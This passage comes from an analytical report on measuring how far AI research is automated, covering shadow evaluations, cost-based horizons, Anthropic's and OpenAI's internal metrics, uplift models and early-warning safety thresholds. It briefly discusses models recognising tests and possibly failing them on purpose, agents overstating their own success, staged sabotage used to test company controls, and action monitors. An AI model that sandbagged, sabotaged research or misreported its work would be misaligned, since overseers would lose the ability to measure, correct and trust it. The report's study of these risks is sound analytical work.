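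This is good evidence that the agents could not have replaced the human researchers on these two papers. By Epoch AI's levels, the agents could lead the building and running of experiments but could not carry out a whole project to a publishable standard. The reviewers may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but that would not explain faults in the drafts such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

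Shadow evaluations are also less likely than a fixed benchmark to go out of date, since researchers keep writing new papers whose answers are not yet online. But it is hard to find authors who will spend days reviewing an agent's work. A company could run dozens of these evaluations on its own unpublished research, since it already employs the right reviewers, but it would then be grading itself.

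### What the same money buys

A time horizon also leaves out how much an agent costs to run, which the philosopher Toby Ord argues could make the trend misleading. If agents manage tasks three times as long each year and cost three times as much, they stay equally competitive with people. If their costs grow faster, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more on each task, and the best agents become less competitive even as their horizons grow.

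Redwood Research replied with an analysis of METR's data. It divided the cost of successful agent runs by what people would cost for the same tasks, and found that this ratio, measured at each model's 50 per cent horizon, had not risen from one model to the next. Even with an agent's spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. This answers Ord's worry for the tasks METR uses. But the ratio leaves out failed runs. At a 50 per cent success rate, a company pays for two runs on average to get one success, and someone has to check which runs succeeded.

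METR has proposed a measure that includes cost directly. The Decoder explains that the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. For example, suppose that an agent and an engineer each try to reduce the cost of running a model, with these invented results:

| Money spent | Reduction by the agent | Reduction by the engineer |
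|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 15% | 6% |
| $10,000 | 17% | 17% |
| $50,000 | 18% | 30% |

The expenditure horizon is $10,000. The agent finds the easy savings almost immediately but then makes little further progress, while the engineer needs time to understand the system before making larger changes. METR has seen this pattern in earlier tests, and RE-Bench shows a similar crossover, measured in hours instead of dollars.

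The expenditure horizon fits the companies' rules better than a time horizon does, because those rules include cost. Google's automation level requires a system to replace a team at about the same total cost, so the system's expenditure horizon would have to be at least as large as the team's budget. Anthropic allows up to five times the cost of the staff, so a system could meet that condition even if people could do the same work for less money. Neither company has said it uses the expenditure horizon. The measure would also be hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can say how much the money improved the result.

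Cost matters for simpler tests too. METR (2026) distinguishes between comparing agents' scores at a fixed budget and comparing how much they must spend to reach a fixed score. The second comparison gives no finite answer for a model that cannot reach the target score at any price. Testers often try to give a model so much computing power that more would not improve its score, but some models may keep improving with every increase. A threshold based on a test score therefore needs a stated budget. Without one, a company could cross its threshold by running an existing model for longer, while a tester with little money could report that the same model was below it.

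### Ruling a level out

A system that could fully replace AI researchers should be able to write a publishable paper, so failing the shadow evaluations can rule that level out, as in METR's template. The extra run on GPT-5.6 Sol used that model's own scaffold, in case the team's software had caused the failures. A model that can recognise a test could also, in principle, choose to fail it, and METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment.

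Passing a test on a research task proves much less than failing it. A system that writes a publishable paper might still be unable to plan a year of research or notice that a colleague's results are wrong. Testers can add more tasks, but together the tasks would have to cover the whole job.

This asymmetry explains why saturation is a problem. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish them from better ones. Favaro and Clark report that SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software, went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years. Models' early failures on the test were evidence that they could not yet do an engineer's job. Passing it removed that evidence without providing equally strong evidence that they could.

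The same thing has happened with the tests companies use to make safety decisions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an August report in which Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic still concluded, partly from its staff's opinions, that its models could not replace all of its researchers.

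Longer tasks would help, but they take a long time to prepare. If METR wanted 20 tasks that each take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, timing five people on each would take 100 person-months, more than eight years of work. Some of those people would fail and provide no usable completion time. If horizons doubled every four months, models that could do month-long tasks might arrive soon after the test was ready. METR could save money by estimating how long the tasks take instead of timing people, but the estimates would add error at the lengths where the measurements are already weakest.

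### From passing tests to faster research

Even a perfect test of ability would leave open how much a model speeds up a company's research. Suppose a task takes a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and she needs c hours to check its work. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her expected time is:

c + (1 − p) × T

If a task would take her 12 hours, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success and checking its work takes four hours, she spends ten hours on average and saves two. If checking takes one hour, she saves five. If it takes more than six, she would be faster on average without the agent. All of these cases are consistent with the same 12-hour time horizon.

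If the success rate rises to 80 per cent, with four hours of checking, her average time falls to 6.4 hours. The higher rate may also lead her to trust the agent on some kinds of task and check less, which saves more time but lets more mistakes through. Researchers can lose weeks by building on an undetected mistake. The time an agent saves depends on the company's staff, its tools and how much of the work people still check, and a test of the model alone cannot measure any of these.

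## Can data from inside AI companies show how far automation has gone?

Tests measure how a model performs on assigned tasks. Finding out how much of a company's research the model does, and whether this speeds up the research, requires the company's own records of who wrote the code, what its processors ran and how its researchers spent their time. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information in 2026. It describes automation better than test scores do, but estimating the pace of progress from it requires assumptions that even colleagues disagree about.

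### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Several serve more than one purpose, but by their main use they fall into three groups:

| Main use | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI's scores on research tasks; its scores compared with those of people and mixed teams; staff reports on how AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how researchers divide their time; the number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |
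| Effect on progress | The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given test score |
| Human oversight | The share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's controls catch; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |

Computing's share of research spending, or capital share, is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research / all research spending × 100

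Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research, $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 60 per cent. If it doubles its computing budget and changes nothing else, the share rises to 75 per cent. Agents may now be doing work that people used to do, or the company may just have paid for a larger training run. Telling these apart requires knowing what the extra computing was used for. If most of the new money went on coding and research agents inside the company, automation is the better explanation.

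The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score is closer to a measure of pace. If a score that took 10²⁵ operations last year takes 4 × 10²⁴ this year, the reduction is 60 per cent, a 2.5-fold improvement. At double the pace, the reduction would be 84 per cent, a 6.25-fold improvement. The percentage gets harder to interpret as progress speeds up, because a 10-fold improvement is a 90 per cent reduction and a 20-fold improvement is only a 95 per cent reduction. Some methods also work better at larger scale, so a company that had only bought more processors could appear to have improved its methods. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

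For defects, a company would take a random sample of AI's work, such as proposed code changes or analyses of experiments, and record how closely people reviewed each item and what faults came to light later. Here are some invented results for 200 code changes in each of two months:

| | Closely reviewed | Lightly reviewed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 of 160 faulty (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
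| July | 2 of 40 faulty (5%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

The overall share has risen by half because the company stopped checking most of AI's work closely. The work is no worse than before at either level of review. A rise among closely reviewed changes would probably have meant that AI's work had become worse or harder to check. The figure can also improve when more faults go unnoticed, because only the faults that someone finds are recorded.

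Counts of attempts by AI systems to subvert research have the same problem, since they miss the best-hidden attempts. Staged attempts help with this. A company instructs a model to sabotage an experiment or plant a weakness in the code, and records how often its controls detect it. This tests the controls, but not whether a model would try such a thing unprompted.

Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the metrics together, partly because several of them can move in unexpected directions. For example, a company might hire more researchers rather than fewer right up to full automation, because AI makes each researcher more valuable as long as some part of the work still needs people.

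Most of the data would have to come from the companies, which may not want to share it. A rival could learn a lot about a company's research from how it divides its computing power, and a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

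### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first set of figures like these in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The best-known figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype. Anthropic's own models used Slack messages and other internal work records to rate the company's work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The share of work that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. According to Mint, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

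An index like this depends on which tasks it includes and how it weights them. Work records overrepresent tasks that generate a lot of text. A researcher who spends a week deciding what to study next may write one Slack message about it, while an agent that runs experiments for the same week produces thousands of lines of output. Unless the weights correct for this, the index will exaggerate AI's share of the work and give the least weight to choosing research directions, where AI seems to be weakest.

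The ratings are a more obvious weakness, because Claude was in effect grading Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard industry method for such measurements. A model that reads the record of a task might accept an agent's own account of its success. It might also miss a conversation in which a researcher told a colleague how to rescue the project.

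How much this matters depends on how many tasks are near the line between AL3 and AL4. If 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, at least 64 per cent was at AL3. A rater that wrongly moved one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the index from 26 to about 32, so an error of several points is plausible. The increase since February is much larger, and a constant bias would largely cancel out when comparing the two months. The rise is probably real if the same rater applied the same rule to the same kinds of records both times. Anthropic could easily test the ratings by asking researchers to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

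It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could then check the index, but might not be able to publish their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

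In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. A separate system examines the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people. The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce roughly 50 to 100 million a week, and a person is asked to look at about one in every one to two million.

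These figures show that people now do little of the checking, but not how well the checking works. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To tell which, readers would need Anthropic to publish the results of staged sabotage attempts.

In one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part that went to AI-driven research. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore seem to use agents relatively heavily, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that AI will speed up capabilities research and leave safety behind. According to Raj, the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as frontier training.

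### OpenAI's agents on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use agents in different phases of their work and how often people have to step in. People intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so a task credited to an agent can also have taken much of a researcher's attention.

Heavy use of AI models is weak evidence that they contribute much to research. A researcher who runs ten agents on one problem and keeps the best answer uses the model ten times as much as a colleague who gets the same answer from one agent.

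*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, takes a sceptical view of OpenAI's data. In his reading, the agents' 80 per cent time horizon on the company's real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula, with β = 1, the 50 per cent horizon would be one hour, and an agent would complete about 20 per cent of four-hour tasks and 11 per cent of eight-hour tasks. These rates would fit well with the amount of help the longer tasks needed. They would also mean that the rapid growth of horizons on METR's tasks had made much less difference to everyday research.

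The measured horizon could also stay flat while agents improve because researchers choose which tasks to give them, and are likely to choose harder ones when a better model arrives. Task length can miss this change, since two tasks can each take a person 15 minutes even though one is routine and the other needs an unusual insight. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving each new model the same set of old tasks. Until it does, Naam's figure is useful mainly as a warning about reliability. It suggests that people cannot yet leave much of this work unchecked, whatever the models can do on tests.

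### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose that a share s of the work becomes k times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The speed-up for the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If half the work becomes 8 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. By Amdahl's law, it can't exceed 2 while the other half takes as long as before. New work can reduce the speed-up further. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and if reviewing the extra code adds a tenth of the original working time, the speed-up falls to about 1.5.

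AI progress also depends on computing power, and economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which each input has an exponent:

progress = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

If progress depends equally on the two, a is 0.5, so quadrupling labour doubles the pace of progress. On these assumptions, making half of a researcher's work eight times faster, a 1.8-fold speed-up overall, would speed up AI progress by only about a third.

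The exponent a is uncertain, and it matters a lot for a threshold set at double the pace of progress. If a is 0.55, a value Greenblatt has suggested, researchers would need to be 3.5 times as productive to reach that threshold. If a is 0.5, they would need to be 4 times as productive, which is close to the 4.3 from Greenblatt's earlier formula.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2.

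Kwa's estimate is higher than the 1.8 above because the speed-up formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code, so it leaves out any benefit from using more code per project. Under that assumption, if coding once took half of researchers' time and now took none, they could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. So if Anthropic's eightfold figure is right, its researchers now use far more code for each hour of other work. Kwa infers that they do this because the extra code is worth having.

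He first uses a formula of the same kind as the one for labour and computing power:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. More code always helps in this formula, but each doubling of code raises research output by only about 41 per cent.

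That may be too generous, since a researcher with no time to interpret results gains little from more code to produce them. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula with a parameter σ, which sets how easily code can take the place of other work. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then:

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

code output = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

With σ = 2 and g = 4.8, the uplift is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5, or 2.9, and code output is 4.8² / 2.9, or about 8, as observed. Other values of σ need a different g to produce the same eightfold increase:

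| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce 8 times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved their time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The agreement is partly luck, because an 8-fold increase in code is close to the increase at which σ matters least, about 7.4-fold. Kwa also considers the lowest values of σ implausible, since they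 would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more.

The larger problem is that new code may be less valuable than old code. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that important experiments depend on. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

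People may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check. Redwood Research raised this objection in 2025, guessing that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Kwa's model partly accounts for this by giving each additional piece of code less value. But it assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps research. If they write more code because it has become fun, or because managers want to see AI used, the eightfold increase is much weaker evidence.

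Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large effects of this kind, and settles on about 2.5. That may be too low, because he assumes AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But colleagues at METR disagree with him, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Anthropic has data that could narrow the range, such as how much of the merged code is still in use a few months later. Without that data, an uplift above 2 is plausible but far from established.

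With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up AI progress by about 1.8 times. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa does not find this reassuring, because computing power is tripling every year and that growth does not count towards a doubling attributed to AI. If computing power grew 8-fold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, his formula would put AI progress at about 5 times its present pace by the time AI's own contribution reached a doubling.

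### What people think AI does for them

A simpler method is to ask researchers how much more they get done. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value, because the two can differ widely. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour, when building it by hand would have taken two working days. She has worked about 16 times as fast, but if she would never have built it by hand, her project has gained very little.

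The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the median answers to METR's three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. For one question, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR asked one question about several dates, and respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

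METR is cautious about these answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

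The earlier error came from METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used models from early 2025 and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. METR ran another trial late that year, but according to Kwa, developers had become so attached to AI that a randomised comparison could no longer measure the effect. METR announced a new design in February 2026. People who refuse to work without AI presumably benefit from it, but the first trial shows that they can misjudge how much.

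If people who report a doubling in value are overestimating by the same 40 percentage points, the true figure is 1.6 times. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI's effect by that much, or even in the same direction.

The largest claim comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a median productivity gain of 4 times in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers careful surveys one of the best ways to assess how much AI speeds up labour, particularly for models that only a company's own staff can use. It criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran this survey or how far it believed the result. If the staff were thinking of speed, their output of valuable research could have grown by much less than 4 times. METR recommends that companies ask about value and survey managers or people who study productivity,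 who may be less biased than the researchers themselves.

### Measuring progress directly

All these estimates try to infer how fast AI is improving from researchers' work, but a company can also measure the improvement directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that all developers report their models' log-perplexity on text the models have not seen. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Lower scores are better. The scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and its most recent models score below 0.8.

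Log-perplexity does not saturate as quickly as most tests, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger TheZvi, points out a large gap. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, despite nearly three years of obvious progress between them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, especially the shift to reasoning models, and log-perplexity does not capture it. Under a safety rule based on this measure, those years would have counted as almost no progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into units differently and trains on different data.

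The results have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, which TheZvi takes as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Even if the acceleration is real, the curve does not show how much of it came from AI and how much from larger computers.

### Which measures give warning

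A useful trigger has to move early enough for a company to prepare. Chan and colleagues class test scores as leading indicators, since a model must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over, but they warn that many of their other metrics record automation that has already happened. The measures move in roughly this order:

| Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | Before automation, by an unknown margin |
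| Permissions for AI systems | When the company decides to let agents act alone, so shortly before they do |
| Anthropic's index, agent use, researchers' time, merged code | While AI is taking over the work |
| Staff surveys | At about the same time, once people have noticed a difference |
| Capital share and number of researchers | After the company has changed its budget and hiring |
| Computing power needed for a given score, log-perplexity | After faster research has produced better models |

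The measures available earliest are the hardest to translate into a level of automation or a pace of progress. Those available last are closest to what Anthropic's and OpenAI's acceleration thresholds describe, but a company that waited for them would have to prepare its safeguards after progress had already sped up. A company knows a model's log-perplexity before training finishes, so a sudden improvement is still a reason to expect new abilities, though OpenAI admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

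Permission lists, which set out what AI agents are allowed to do within a company, deserve more attention than they get. They take little work to compile, and a company has to decide whether agents may start a training run or change production code before any authorized agent does so. The lists would be misleading if staff routinely made exceptions or approved agents' requests without reviewing them.

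None of these measures necessarily rises in proportion to the danger. Suppose choosing research directions takes 5 per cent of researchers' hours and AI does all the rest instantly. By the speed-up formula, research can be at most 20 times as fast as before, because people still have to make those choices. If AI then learned to choose directions instantly too, an index weighted by hours would rise by only five points, from 95 to 100, but the speed of research would now be limited only by the supply of computing power.

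## Can a safety trigger work when capability rises gradually?

A company that knew exactly how capable its models were would still have to decide when to act. If each model is only slightly better than the last, it may never seem to be the right time.

Suppose a company believes that a system with a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, would be dangerous without much stronger safeguards. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 4 per cent a week, so the version that reaches 160 hours is only slightly more capable than last week's, which reached 154. If last week's version was safe enough to use, this week's probably is too. Holding it back would clearly put the company behind rivals that are improving just as fast, while the extra risk from another 4 per cent is too small to measure. Nor can anyone explain why the limit should be 160 hours rather than 140 or 200.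 The same reasoning will apply just as well next week. After a year of such decisions, none of which looked reckless, the company is using a system with eight times the horizon.

Dean Ball describes the underlying problem in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, writing that the automation of AI research is "unlikely to ‘happen’ in one recognizably discrete event" and that in an important sense it is already happening. He thinks automated research justifies targeted policy whether or not it transforms the field, and he doesn't conclude that governments should wait.

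The case against thresholds has the same form as the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away never turns a heap into something else. By repeating that step, we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. In the same way, a company can't show that a much more capable system is safe just by pointing out that every step towards it was small.

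An arbitrary number is also less of a problem than it seems. If danger rises smoothly, thresholds at 150 and 170 hours give nearly the same protection. Postponement is a more serious problem, because a company that decides afresh with each model will find every time that one more step adds hardly any risk. It therefore has to choose the number in advance and keep to it even when it looks arbitrary.

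### Legal limits on continuous quantities

Lawmakers often set fixed thresholds for things that change gradually. In England and Wales, it is an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, while in Scotland the limit is 50. Alcohol affects people the same way in both places, and drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at either limit. The age of adulthood in English law was 21 until 1970 and has been 18 since then, although people's judgement matures gradually. These thresholds are arbitrary within a range, but they work because everyone knows what they are and a driver can't dispute the limit at the roadside.

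The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses when a fixed line like this is worth having. In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with the 80-milligram limit. With a standard, such as a ban on driving while unfit, a court decides this afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Rules take more work to write, since lawmakers have to settle in advance how much alcohol is too much. But drivers and courts can then apply them easily, and people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules are therefore most useful when the same situation comes up very often. However, they catch some people who would have done no harm and miss others who do. English law reduces the second problem by also having a standard, so a driver below the limit can still commit an offence by being unfit to drive.

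Kaplow's main reason for preferring rules does not apply to automated AI research, because only a handful of companies will face the decision, and each only a few times. The best reason for a rule here is that it is harder to argue with than a standard when a company wants to continue. A standard influences drivers because they expect a court to judge them, but an AI company mostly judges itself, and if it loses control of a system, a later judgement may be of little use. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is already partly a standard, because someone has to judge whether automated research is a plausible cause of a doubling in pace.

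A legal alcohol limit for drivers is easier to measure, enforce and correct than a threshold for AI research capability. A police officer can take a breath test in a few minutes, while METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and trusted none of them. Police are independent of the drivers they test, and drivers can't change the limit. AI companies run most of the tests, decide what the results mean and can rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic has done several times since 2024. Lawmakers can study thousands of crashes to learn how risk rises with alcohol, and can change a limit that turns out to be wrong. Nobody has a comparable record of companies losing control of automated research. Age limits are even easier to apply, since everyone knows years ahead when a child will turn 18.

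Anthropic expected its capability thresholds to mark clear moments at which it could strengthen its safeguards and show other companies and governments the evidence for doing the same. In practice, it found them "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

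### How early the warning has to come

A company can allow for slow and imprecise measurement by setting its trigger well below the dangerous level. Experts at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety recommended that developers "set early-warning thresholds", and *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) starts from that recommendation. A company that sets such a threshold has to decide how far below the dangerous level it should be.

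The answer depends on four quantities:

- T is the time in which capability doubles.
- L is the time the company needs to build the safeguards.
- I is the interval between tests.
- e is the error factor, or how many times more capable the system may be than the test result suggests.

In the worst case, a test puts the system just below the trigger, so the company does nothing for I months. The next test finds it above the trigger, and the company then needs L months to build the safeguards. During those L + I months, capability doubles (L + I) / T times. The system may also have been e times better than the first test suggested. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the trigger therefore has to be:

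trigger = dangerous level / (e × 2^((L + I) / T))

Suppose capability doubles every four months, the safeguards take six months to build, the company tests every three months, and the true horizon may be twice the measured one. The margin is 2 × 2^(9/4), or about 9.5. If the dangerous level is 160 hours, the company has to act when the measured horizon reaches about 17 hours. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has shown that 160 hours is the dangerous level.

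The trigger moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change from the example | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17 hours |
| Tests every month | 6.7 | 24 hours |
| Safeguards take three months to build | 5.7 | 28 hours |
| Safeguards are ready in advance | 3.4 | 48 hours |
| True horizon may be four times the measured one | 19 | 8.4 hours |
| Capability doubles every two months | 45 | 3.5 hours |

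Building the safeguards in advance helps most, since it removes L. It may also be the only realistic option, because six months could be an optimistic estimate of L. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and activated the safeguards for the third of its safety levels in May 2025, 20 months later. That is only a rough guide to L, since for part of that time the company had no model that needed them. But if L were 20 months, the trigger would be about an hour and a half, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed that in METR's tests. For some safeguards, the company doesn't control L. Anthropic quotes a RAND report finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

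Gradual progress makes it hard to say where the danger starts, but it also makes it possible to act beforehand. An early-warning threshold only works if capability rises in steps small enough for a test to catch it on the way up. If a single new model could jump from a horizon of ten hours to one of 200, it would pass both the trigger and the dangerous level at once, and the margin of 9.5 would not help.

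The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that makers of advanced AI models can follow to comply with the AI Act, already requires some of these inputs. A company that signs it has to define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the company has to state its assumptions. It also has to run lighter tests at set points, which it can define by time, by the computing power used in training or by who has access to the model. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the safety margin must allow for gaps in the tests and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The formula above doesn't account for people getting around safeguards, since it treats safeguards as sufficient once they exist.

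Another way to get an early warning is to look for a different skill rather than a lower score. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* borrows from the analysis of nuclear accidents and breaks a dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the ability requires. For research, one such skill might be telling whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a bug. A system that can't do this can't run a research programme alone, however well it codes. But a system might gain this skill years before full automation or only weeks before, so a company that relied on it as a warning would still have to estimate how much time it had left.

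### When progress speeds up

The least reliable input is probably T, because the danger is a system that speeds up AI progress. A trigger at 17 hours leaves room for 2.25 doublings, after allowing for the error factor. At four months per doubling, the company has the nine months it needs. At two months per doubling, it has only four and a half months, and up to three of those may pass before the next test, which could leave six weeks for work that takes six months.

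The company may also notice the change too late. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, then after two months the horizon has doubled, when the company expected it to grow by about 40 per cent. It is only 1.4 times as long as expected, well within an error factor of two. The gap reaches a factor of two after four months, when the horizon is four times as long as it was before the change. Someone watching only the trend would therefore use up most of the margin before being confident that the margin was too small.

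Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Google can test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. But a company will usually discover an acceleration late, so it would be safer to set the trigger for a faster pace than it has observed. In the example, that would mean acting at 3.5 hours instead of 17. If progress stays at its old rate, however, the lower trigger could bring in expensive safeguards long before they are needed.

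A forecast can partly replace a fixed margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's requirement for additional safeguards on models "that have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, including during development. This lets OpenAI act early, but the forecast also depends on T, and a company that wants to continue can choose an optimistic forecast.

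If the warning still comes too late, the company can stop making the model more capable until the safeguards are ready. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready. A pause can make up for a margin that was too small, but only while the company still controls the model and is willing to fall behind its rivals.

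### Tests that find danger late

The error factor of two was also a guess. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to think about how large it should be. The paper places every danger on a single scale and treats the result of a set of tests as the highest level that any test detects. In this model, a system can't pass a test for something it can't do, so the result may be too low but never too high.

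How low it tends to be depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the tests have detected a threshold is:

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−r × d)

Here d is how far the system has gone past the threshold, and exp is the exponential function, which is unrelated to the error factor e. Suppose we measure d in doublings and set r at 1. The chance of detection is zero at the threshold, 63 per cent one doubling later, 86 per cent after two doublings and 95 per cent after three. On average, the tests detect the crossing one doubling late, which corresponds to the error factor of two in the example. But a company that wants to be 95 per cent sure of detecting the crossing has to allow for three doublings, a factor of eight. Its margin then rises to about 38, and its trigger falls from 17 hours to about four.

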